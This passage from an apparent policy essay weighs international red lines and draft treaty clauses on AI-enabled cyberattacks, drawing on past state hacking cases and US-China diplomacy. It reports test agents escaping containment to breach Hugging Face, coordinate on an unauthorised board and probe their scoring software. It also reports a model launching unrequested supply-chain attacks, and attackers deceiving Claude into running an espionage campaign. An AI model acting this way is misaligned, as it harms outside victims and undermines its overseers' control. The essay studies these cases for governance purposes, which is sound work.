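With 50 flaws and a *q* of 2%, that chance is 64%, and with 200 flaws it is 98%. AI would probably raise *q* as well, because rivals with similar models will tend to find the same flaws. But manufacturers can use AI too, and each flaw they fix shrinks every government's stock. The argument therefore depends on whether AI helps governments collect flaws faster than it helps manufacturers remove them. Outsiders cannot tell, because governments do not publish how many flaws they hold.

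Attack tools leaked and spread before AI played any part in them. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus, which the United States and Britain blame on North Korea, spread through a flaw in Windows. By most accounts the US National Security Agency had found the flaw and kept it for its own use, until unknown hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, a 2018 Nature article by Taddeo and Floridi, says that WannaCry crippled hundreds of computer systems in Britain's health service, which had to cancel 20,000 appointments. A month later the NotPetya virus, which the article links to Russia, cost Merck, Maersk and FedEx around $300 million each.

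Microsoft had issued a fix for the Windows flaw two months before WannaCry, so the damage fell on organisations that had not installed it. A leaked AI model would be harder to deal with because no single fix would be enough. Anyone with a copy could use it to look for new flaws.

Taddeo and Floridi, two philosophers at Oxford, worried most about speed. They expected states to let AI answer cyberattacks automatically. They thought this would make deterrence possible, because an algorithm can trace an attack to a computer and disable that computer without identifying the attacker. But attackers often work through hijacked machines. If a Russian intruder attacked an American company through a server in a Chinese hospital, an automatic response would disable the hospital's server. Chinese defence software might then register an American attack and respond within minutes. Taddeo and Floridi feared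 that such exchanges would escalate and could end in a physical attack. Their claim about deterrence is less convincing, because the Russian intruder would lose only the use of someone else's server.

### Three proposals, from 2018 to 2025

Taddeo and Floridi wanted states to regulate AI in cyber operations, rather than ban it, by agreeing on which targets were legitimate and which responses were proportionate. Allies would have to test AI defences against one another before deploying them, and would share the most dangerous vulnerabilities they found. An authority such as the UN Security Council would rule on breaches, and states would punish offenders with sanctions. The enforcement plan is the weakest part, because the United States, Russia and China can each veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves.

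The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a much stricter proposal in Beijing in March 2024. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The word "able" means the proposal limits what developers may build, whatever their intentions. Developers would have to show that a system could not carry out such attacks, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

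The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic. This is weak evidence about Chinese policy, because it comes from the organisers and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, has over 300 prominent signatories. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular line, but one of its examples is a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". An agent here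 is an AI model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions.

SpaceDaily's report on the launch listed cyberattacks in general among the uses that red lines might forbid. The campaign's own example is much narrower. A government that built an attack agent and kept it on a military network would not have released it, so a ban with this wording would not cover state arsenals.

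The Future Society, one of the two organisations that run the campaign, brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London in December 2025. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants worried about AI systems that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can respond. But the cyber red lines they discussed were a ban on models that can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking output, and limits on outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Neither would stop a state from building an AI attack tool. Agreeing that AI-run cyberattacks are unacceptable seems easier than specifying what a government should give up.

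### Four ways to draw the line

The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines against unacceptable uses, which restrict people, from red lines against unacceptable behaviours, which restrict AI systems. It lists breaking into computer systems as an unacceptable behaviour. An agreement between states needs finer distinctions, because a government could make promises about its targets, its procedures, its technology or the companies in its territory.

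A target clause might read:

> No state will use AI to disrupt, corrupt or destroy another state's power, water, health or financial systems, or its nuclear command and warning systems.

This norm is close to what Taddeo and Floridi wanted, and it overlaps with the UN norm on critical infrastructure that states have already accepted. If it is wrong to shut down a hospital, it is already wrong to do so with AI. The main reason to mention AI is to stop a government from blaming the software for choosing the hospital.

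An autonomy clause would extend the idea of human control to cyber operations:

> No state will let an AI system enter another state's computers unless a person has approved that target and can stop the operation.

The clause avoids the phrase "fully autonomous" because that threshold could exclude too many weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) shows that definitions of lethal autonomous weapons often set such extreme thresholds that they exclude most of the systems armies already use. Cyber weapons would raise the same problem, since someone nearly always starts the operation. But the clause would not prevent an officer from approving a list of 5,000 targets as easily as a list of one.

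A development clause would restrict the technology itself:

> No state will build, sell or give away an AI system that can break into well-defended networks without human help, or allow its companies to do so.

This is the closest of the four to the Beijing statement. Drafters could weaken it by banning only sale and release, as the Global Call's example does, and letting governments keep what they build.

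A control clause would make each state responsible for agents that operate from its territory:

> Each state will require anyone who runs AI agents from its territory to keep them out of computers they have no permission to enter. If a state learns that such an agent has broken into a computer abroad, it will make the operator stop the agent and will promptly inform the state concerned.

The control clause does not depend on intent. Herpig (2025) takes a similar approach to state-backed operations in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, which lists lacking or losing operational control as one of seven signs of irresponsibility. The clause would also apply that standard to private companies.

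### Testing the clauses on three cases

| Clause | A model finds flaws for repair | Agents run an espionage campaign | A company's test agent breaches a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Allowed | Allowed, because spying does not disrupt anything | Not covered, because no state used the agent |
| Autonomy | Allowed, with the owner's permission | Allowed if a person approved each target | Not covered, unless the clause also binds companies |
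| Development | Forbidden if the model could also attack unaided | Forbidden if the agents can work unaided | Forbidden if the agent can work unaided |
| Control | Allowed, with the owner's permission | Forbidden | Covered: the state must stop it and inform the victim's state |

To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code, guesses where it might fail and writes a short test to exploit that weakness. If the test works, the flaw is real and the manufacturer has a good reason to fix it. The test is also a simple weapon, and a model that can reliably write such tests may be able to break into a network. The development clause would therefore forbid some of the best tools for repairing software.

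Drafters could forbid only systems "designed to" break into networks. This would allow the repair model, but also any attack tool whose maker called it a security product. It would also miss general-purpose models, which aren't designed specifically for attack.

In the espionage case, intelligence officers give AI agents a list of foreign ministries. The agents find ways in, collect passwords and sort through the files. In 2025, Anthropic reported the first state-linked campaign of roughly this kind. The target clause allows such spying because it doesn't disable any systems, and the officers only have to approve the list to comply with the autonomy clause. The development clause may punish the wrong state, because the officers could rent a commercial model from a company in another country.

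The control clause forbids the campaign outright, so there is reason to doubt that major powers would sign it. They would probably demand an exemption for their own intelligence services. The clause would then cover companies and criminals, but not the governments with the most skilled hackers. It could still be useful if Chinese operators ran their agents on American servers, because the United States would have to make the server company shut the agents down.

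The third case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

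An agreement among states not to use AI for cyberattacks "with hostile intent" would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even though hundreds of agents broke into the company. OpenAI had not meant to harm Hugging Face, no government had ordered the attack, and the agents were looking for information about their own test. Hugging Face also could not have used intent to decide how worried to be, because a defender usually cannot tell what an intruder came to do.

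Both companies are American, so no state broke a promise to another. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Of the four clauses, only the control clause would require the United States to tell another government what had happened.

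Even that duty might work too slowly. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For a week after the attack ended, the US government could not have told anyone whose agents they were. A workable control clause would have to require companies to record what their agents do and monitor them while they run.

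### What a capability threshold would face

A development clause needs a test for deciding which models it covers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has published results that show how hard it would be to write one. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it looked at a measure developed by METR: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that models complete 80% of the time. It found that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months. If that pace continued through two years of negotiations, the length would grow by a factor of

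2^(24/4.2) ≈ 52.

If models could handle ten-minute tasks when the talks opened, they would handle tasks of almost nine hours by the time the talks closed. METR's measure is not specific to hacking, but the institute's own cyber tests also showed faster progress than the earlier trend.

In September 2026 the institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier's software, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the assignment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The tests were simulated, so these figures do not show how often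 either model would succeed against a real company.

They do show that "able" is hard to define. Under a 10% threshold, Astra would count as able and Sol would not. But if Sol had a 6.3% chance on each attempt and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts would be 1 − 0.937^40, or about 93%. Someone who can run a model many times cheaply therefore does not need it to be reliable on each attempt.

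The result also depends on which version the inspectors test. OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so that version might pass a test that the underlying model would fail. A thief who stole the model's files might not get the safeguards. Inspectors worried about theft should therefore test the model without safeguards, while those worried about misuse by customers should test the public version.

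Companies already set thresholds for themselves. The Global Call cites OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model with a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing it. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release was consistent with the rule if the safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were. A similar threshold in an international agreement would probably lead to disputes about safeguards more often than it stopped anyone from building a model.

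### Objections and replies

One objection is that defenders need the same models as attackers. This is nearly decisive against the development clause but weak against the other three clauses, because they let defenders use any model on systems they have permission to test.

Companies could also give their strongest models to defenders first, as OpenAI did with Astra's full capabilities. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and China would have little reason to trust an American company's list, since those on it could use their early access to find flaws and exploit them.

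The balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly organisations repair their systems. A bank may install a fix within days, while a water company may wait months for a safe moment to restart its equipment. The same model could therefore help defenders more than attackers at the bank, but do the opposite at the water company. The Global Call's example would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents that discover and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This is a sensible description of the danger, but a model could fit it in one industry and not in another.

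Another objection is that rivals will not stop. A state that stopped building attack models while its rival continued could fall behind without knowing it. The Future Society reports that participants in London thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China, and expected governments and companies to cite national security to evade such limits. The objection is much weaker against the control clause. An agent that breaks into a foreign network without orders brings its government blame and no planned military benefit, so a government has good reason to prevent this even if its rivals do not. Doing so would still slow testing and add some cost for its companies.

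The last objection is that nobody can tell whether a state has broken the norm. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect what an AI system might do before it does it. A government can also copy an AI model's files onto a server that inspectors don't know about.

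This is a serious problem for the development clause. It is almost as serious for the autonomy clause, because a victim's records may show what an intruder did but not whether an officer approved it. The target and control clauses concern events the victim can observe, such as a power cut or an intruder still active a day after the victim complained. The victim would still have to work out where the attack came from.

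The control clause is therefore the best place to start, and the target clause is a reasonable addition. But together they would restrict less than the norm's name suggests. If the control clause exempted state agencies, a government could obey both clauses and still build AI weapons for use against military networks. The development clause would do most to prevent that, but it is the hardest to check and would burden defenders the most.

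### The United States, China and the incident channel

Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to give up AI-enabled cyber operations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The same article reports that Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the countries' interests would not always coincide. He still wanted talks that would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

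Bessent's speech and Xi's appeal in Shenzhen both concerned dangers that the two countries share. A government can want to reduce those dangers and still use AI to break into the other country's networks. The two countries were also still competing over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions as a threat to the improvement in relations.

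The most concrete step so far is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the US and Chinese governments announced on 25 and 26 September after Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Both also promised a wider dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange by or in November. The countries agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

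As of the Shenzhen summit, there was no public sign that the channel was operating. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides had agreed to establish it. The announcements did not define "incident" or specify who would answer a message. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the talks, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same preview, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

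The channel could help in a case like the July breach. An American official could tell Beijing that a company's agents had entered a Chinese network without anyone ordering it, and explain how to block them. A government that had ordered an attack could send the same message as an excuse, so the message alone would prove little. It would be more believable if the sender also identified the computers the agents were running on and showed that the company had shut them down. The channel would not help during an attack if the company did not yet know that the agents were its own.

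The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is trying to bring companies into the discussion. In the summer of 2026 it set up a centre on AI, peace and security, with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. That October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the institute's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

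UNIDIR's plan for voluntary guidelines on responsible industry behaviour is more specific, and it is more relevant to the July breach because a company had designed the test and was responsible for containing the agents. But UNIDIR is writing the guidelines for military AI, and OpenAI was testing its own models. A company in the same position could reasonably conclude that the guidelines did not apply to it.

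## Whether states keep the cyber norms they have accepted

The target clause for AI would largely restate the norm on critical infrastructure that UN members accepted in 2015. Their behaviour since then is the best available guide to what a new norm on AI or nuclear command systems could achieve.

### The eleven norms of 2015

The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains eleven norms negotiated by experts from 20 states. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states took part: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan. That December the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the report. It did so by consensus, meaning that no state objected, so India and North Korea accepted the norms too. However, the norms are explicitly voluntary, and no government signed anything.

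Most of the norms ask states to cooperate or to look after their own networks, for example by reporting software flaws. Three concern harm to other states:

- A state should not carry out or knowingly support digital activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it from serving the public, if the activity breaches the state's obligations under international law.
- A state should not harm another state's official computer emergency response teams, which help victims of cyberattacks, or use its own teams to attack anyone.
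- A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful digital acts.

The United States had been promoting the norms on infrastructure and response teams, according to *The 2015 GGE Report* by CFR, an American think tank. The infrastructure norm has large gaps. It does not cover accidents or forbid anything that international law allows. In wartime, an army may sometimes lawfully attack a power station that supplies enemy forces, and the norm does not stop it from using malware to do so.

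Later guidance in the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lets each state decide which of its own infrastructure is critical. The examples include energy, water, finance and elections. A government could add its missile-warning radars, but the norm is mainly about services to the public, so it gives nuclear command systems weak protection at best.

The 2021 guidance also explains the norm on territory, under which a government should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful operation from its territory once it learns of the operation or the victim reports it in good faith. The government is not expected to monitor all traffic in the country. This norm is the closest existing rule to the control clause for AI agents, but it does not require a government to prevent operations it does not know about.

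### The permanent UN body

For two decades, temporary UN groups discussed these norms. In July 2025 the last group reaffirmed all eleven norms in its *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) and agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Its members noted that AI models had made malicious digital activity easier but did not adopt a norm about it.

The new body spent much of 2026 on procedure. In March it elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair. Russia complained about how the candidacy had been handled but did not oppose her, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). The session ended without agreement on an agenda.

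The members adopted one in July, at the first substantive plenary. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) summarises the debate, in which France, Japan and Brazil were among the states worried about AI. López confirmed who would run two working groups, one on new threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states protect it. Both were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

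*Всемирный механизм в действии*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says states mainly disagree over whether new rules should be legally binding. Russia and several other states want binding rules, while most Western states want them to stay voluntary. Russia also kept many outside experts away. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of 92 organisations that applied were rejected, and that Russia had objected to 43 of them. Kommersant adds that European states rejected some Russian organisations.

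The UN's new Global Mechanism has no obvious way to decide whether a state has broken a norm. It works by consensus, so an accused state could block any finding against itself. In an automatic transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Russia answers an Italian complaint about attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure by accusing Ukraine of attacking Russian infrastructure. Ukraine then defends publicly blaming attackers, and the delegates move on.

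### Operations that damaged infrastructure

The table compares five attacks on infrastructure and two cases in which intruders gained access without causing known damage.

| Operation | Who was blamed | The accused state's answer | Publicly known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Denial | European sanctions and American charges against officers, both in 2020 |
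| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Denial | American sanctions in 2018, then the same European sanctions and American charges |
| Iranian bank and cryptocurrency exchange, June 2025 | Israel, by researchers and journalists | No acknowledgement | None specific to the attacks |
| Polish energy companies, December 2025 | Russian intelligence services | Russia routinely denies such attacks | Public exposure |
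| Caracas blackout, January 2026 | The United States | Hints, without details | None specific to the blackout |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023 | China | Denial, and a claim that the United States invented the story | Loss of access to hijacked routers |
| Chinese national time service, exposed in 2025 | US National Security Agency | No confirmation, and accusations against China | Public exposure |

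The first Ukrainian blackout came on 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly adopted its resolution. Intruders took over operators' computers at three power companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, malware designed to send commands directly to substation equipment blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

Russia and Ukraine were already in armed conflict, so Russia could have argued that the grid was a lawful military target. Instead, it denied responsibility. The outages brought no obvious military advantage, and if Russia was responsible, they probably breached the norm.

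NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It hit Ukrainian banks, power companies and hospitals before reaching the multinational companies whose losses Taddeo and Floridi describe. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at over $10 billion. The norm applies only to intentional damage, and the attackers may not have meant to cripple a Danish shipping company, so the norm may cover the Ukrainian losses but not most of the foreign ones.

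The attack on Poland is a clearer case, because Russia and Poland were not at war. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attacks came during cold, snowy weather, and CERT Polska, the country's emergency response team, found that their only purpose was destruction. In August CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heating plant in the same campaign.

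The cyberattacks in Poland did not cut off electricity or heating. Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, reports that the attackers hit industrial equipment as well as office computers, but disrupted only communications. The attacks should still count as a breach, since the norm covers damage to infrastructure even when the public loses no service. A Polish minister said the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to The Record's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*.

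Investigators disagree about which Russian service was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the Polish team blamed a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to Sandworm, the military intelligence unit blamed for NotPetya. The disagreement matters for sanctions against particular officers, but under the norm Russia would be responsible in either case.

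The United States and its allies face accusations too. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were exchanging missiles, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. The next day it took about $90 million from the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses where nobody could recover it. Researchers and journalists have long linked the group to Israel. The group said the bank financed Iran's armed forces. Such financing might make the bank a lawful target in some lawyers' view, but ordinary customers also lost access to their accounts.

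On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Donald Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had been "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), which quotes him, notes that the public rarely hears about such operations. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, unnamed officials told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars.

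The evidence on what caused the Caracas blackout is mixed. Brumfield (2026), in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, cites videos and photographs of physical damage at three or more substations. CyberScoop notes that reports of a cyberattack included no forensic evidence or technical details. Malware and explosives together are the most likely explanation, but nobody outside the operation can say how much of the blackout each caused.

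Whether the cyber part of the raid broke the norm depends on whether the whole raid was legal. Many international lawyers considered the raid a violation of the UN Charter's ban on force, and on that view an intentional cyberattack on the grid also broke the norm. The American government defended the raid as lawful. The norm therefore adds little here, because applying it first requires settling that much larger dispute.

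Trump's remark may damage the norm more than the blackout did. Russia at least denies attacking power grids, which implies that such attacks are wrong. A president who hints at one as an achievement makes them seem more acceptable. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that secrecy about what cyber operations contributed also has strategic consequences.

Years without a major cyber blackout do not by themselves show that states are complying with the norms, because a government that can bomb a power station has less need to hack one. Since 2022, Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than Russian hackers ever did.

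### Access without damage

In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers were hard to notice because they mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' computers. Because the networks contained little that a spy would want, the agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt the companies in a crisis.

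The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan. The American participants inferred this from vague remarks, and China publicly denies the operation.

On a plain reading, the infrastructure norm has the same gap as a nuclear norm that banned only disruption, because it allows a state to gain access and wait. The passwords Volt Typhoon stole could also have been used for spying, and nobody has shown that the hackers had installed anything destructive. This makes it harder to argue that their preparation was already part of an attack, as placing a bomb under a bridge would be.

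Volt Typhoon was dangerous but probably did not breach the infrastructure norm, and other norms fit it only loosely. States should try to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions", but that phrase comes from a norm about supply chains and most naturally describes a manufacturer hiding a back door in a product. The intrusions may have violated American sovereignty, though states disagree about whether entering a foreign network is enough to do so.

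The United States has reasons to leave the gap open. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American operators had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said that the National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, which banks, power companies and telephone networks rely on. According to the ministry, the intruders had also tried to reach a system from which they could have disrupted the time signal. China has not published enough for outsiders to confirm this, but the accusation closely resembles the American one about Volt Typhoon.

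A ban on placing the means of disruption, like the one in the draft nuclear clause, would cover all three cases. But it would require each government to stop something it is probably doing, which is a reason to expect little progress.

### The US-Chinese promise on commercial secrets

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the digital theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. This political commitment did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year the United States had discovered the theft of personnel records on about 21.5 million people from a government agency. It blamed Chinese hackers for the theft, which the commitment would not have prohibited.

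The best-known measurement is a 2016 count by FireEye, an American security company, of network break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. Active break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported in October 2015 that Chinese hackers were still trying to enter American technology and drug companies, and that one attempt had come the day after the announcement. The two findings are compatible, because many break-ins can remain after a large decline.

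FireEye's count has two weaknesses as evidence that the promise reduced break-ins. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. And a security company can count only the intrusions it detects. If the number of break-ins halves while the share the company detects falls from 50% to 10%, its count drops by 90%.

The rival explanation is Xi's reform of the Chinese armed forces, which he began planning in early 2014. His campaign against corruption made it riskier for military hackers to steal secrets for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved military cyber units into a new force, and much of the economic spying passed to the civilian Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more careful. This explains the early decline and why the company may have been missing more of the intrusions.

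American pressure overlapped with the reform. The Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with economic spying in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. By FireEye's account, the steepest fall came that summer, before Xi's visit. The threat of sanctions may therefore have contributed more to the fall than the promise did, although the promise gave Xi a dignified way to respond.

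By November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency had said publicly that China was breaking the agreement. A month later the United States charged two Chinese men with working for the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies, partly by breaking into firms that managed other companies' computers. China called the accusations fabricated. A trade war had begun by then, so China had less to gain from keeping the agreement.

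The promise probably contributed to a real but temporary reduction, though nobody can separate its effect from those of the reform and the sanctions threat. Even so, the promise has a better record than the infrastructure norm has against Russia. The forbidden act was fairly specific, both leaders had made the promise personally, and the United States had a credible penalty ready.

### The list Biden gave Putin

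In May 2021 criminals whom the United States believed to be in Russia attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down the main fuel supply for the American East Coast for several days. Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be "off limits" to attack.

The list followed the US government's 16 categories of critical infrastructure, which include energy, water, hospitals and finance, but also food, commercial buildings and the defence industry. It made clear what the United States considered critical. The UN norm leaves each state to decide this for itself. But the list covered so much of the economy that almost any serious attack would have violated it. It could also suggest that anything outside the 16 categories was acceptable to attack.

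Unlike Xi in 2015, Putin did not publicly accept the American terms. He denied that Russia was behind the attacks and agreed only to talks between experts. In September 2021 a ransomware gang attacked an Iowa farm cooperative, even though food was on the list. The gang told the cooperative that it did not count as critical.

In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil, saying it was acting on an American request. Russia's invasion of Ukraine six weeks later ended most cooperation. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion article, claims that no state has ever applied the norm on territory, and cites fraud compounds operating openly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The REvil arrests are at least a partial exception. They also suggest that Russia could act against criminals when it saw a political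 benefit, and had previously tolerated them.

### State-linked spying with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them.

According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude small tasks one at a time. They told the model it worked for a security company testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators stepped in at four to six main decision points in each attack, such as when to move from scouting to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company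 discovered the campaign in September and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts and warning victims as it went.

Independent security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders, or the evidence that linked the group to the Chinese state. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when people take AI attacks seriously. Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said China opposes hacking.

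The 80% to 90% figure is especially hard to interpret. If an attack takes 1,000 commands and five human decisions, the AI has done over 99% of the steps, but people have still made the most important choices. Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The report is good evidence that state-linked hackers can hand much of the routine work to a commercial model, but weaker evidence that the model could have run the campaign alone.

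Known cases since then have been less dramatic. In February 2026 Google reported that a Chinese state-linked group had used its Gemini model to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets. Google had no sign that those attacks succeeded. Earlier, in July 2025, Ukraine's emergency response team described malware, probably Russian, that asked a language model for commands while running on a victim's computer. Companies can report only what they detect on their own services, so a government that runs its own model would probably not appear in such reports.

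No existing UN norm clearly forbade the campaign that Anthropic described. The attackers copied information and are not known to have damaged infrastructure. The norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts would apply only if the spying was such an act, which states dispute. If the attackers were using computers in the United States, the norm would also have applied to the American government, but only once it knew.

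The promise Obama and Xi made in 2015 is more relevant, because the targets included technology and chemical companies. If the attackers worked for the Chinese government and took trade secrets to help Chinese companies, China broke that promise. Anthropic did not publish enough about the stolen data to show that this happened, and an intelligence service might want the same files for military reasons.

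## Whether a norm can work without trust

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping did not trust each other when they made their promise about commercial spying in 2015, yet the spying fell for a while. Supporters of the three proposed norms hope for something similar. Trusting a rival, in this debate, means believing that it would rather keep a bargain than profit from breaking it. A norm is supposed to work without that belief, for four reasons:

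1. Two rivals can both be better off if both hold back than if neither does.
2. A public rule tells both of them what holding back means.
3. Each notices enough of the other's breaches.
4. A breach costs the state that commits it more than it gains.

None of these premises requires goodwill. Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* (1984) that norms can affect behaviour "even if they do not embody common ideals", because self-interested governments use them to adjust to one another.

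There is no world government to punish a breach. Keohane (1986) writes in *Reciprocity in international relations* that whatever produces cooperation must be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Any punishment therefore has to come from the victim or from other states. Keohane distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as when two countries cut tariffs on each other's goods. Under diffuse reciprocity, members of a group behave well towards one another without keeping strict accounts.

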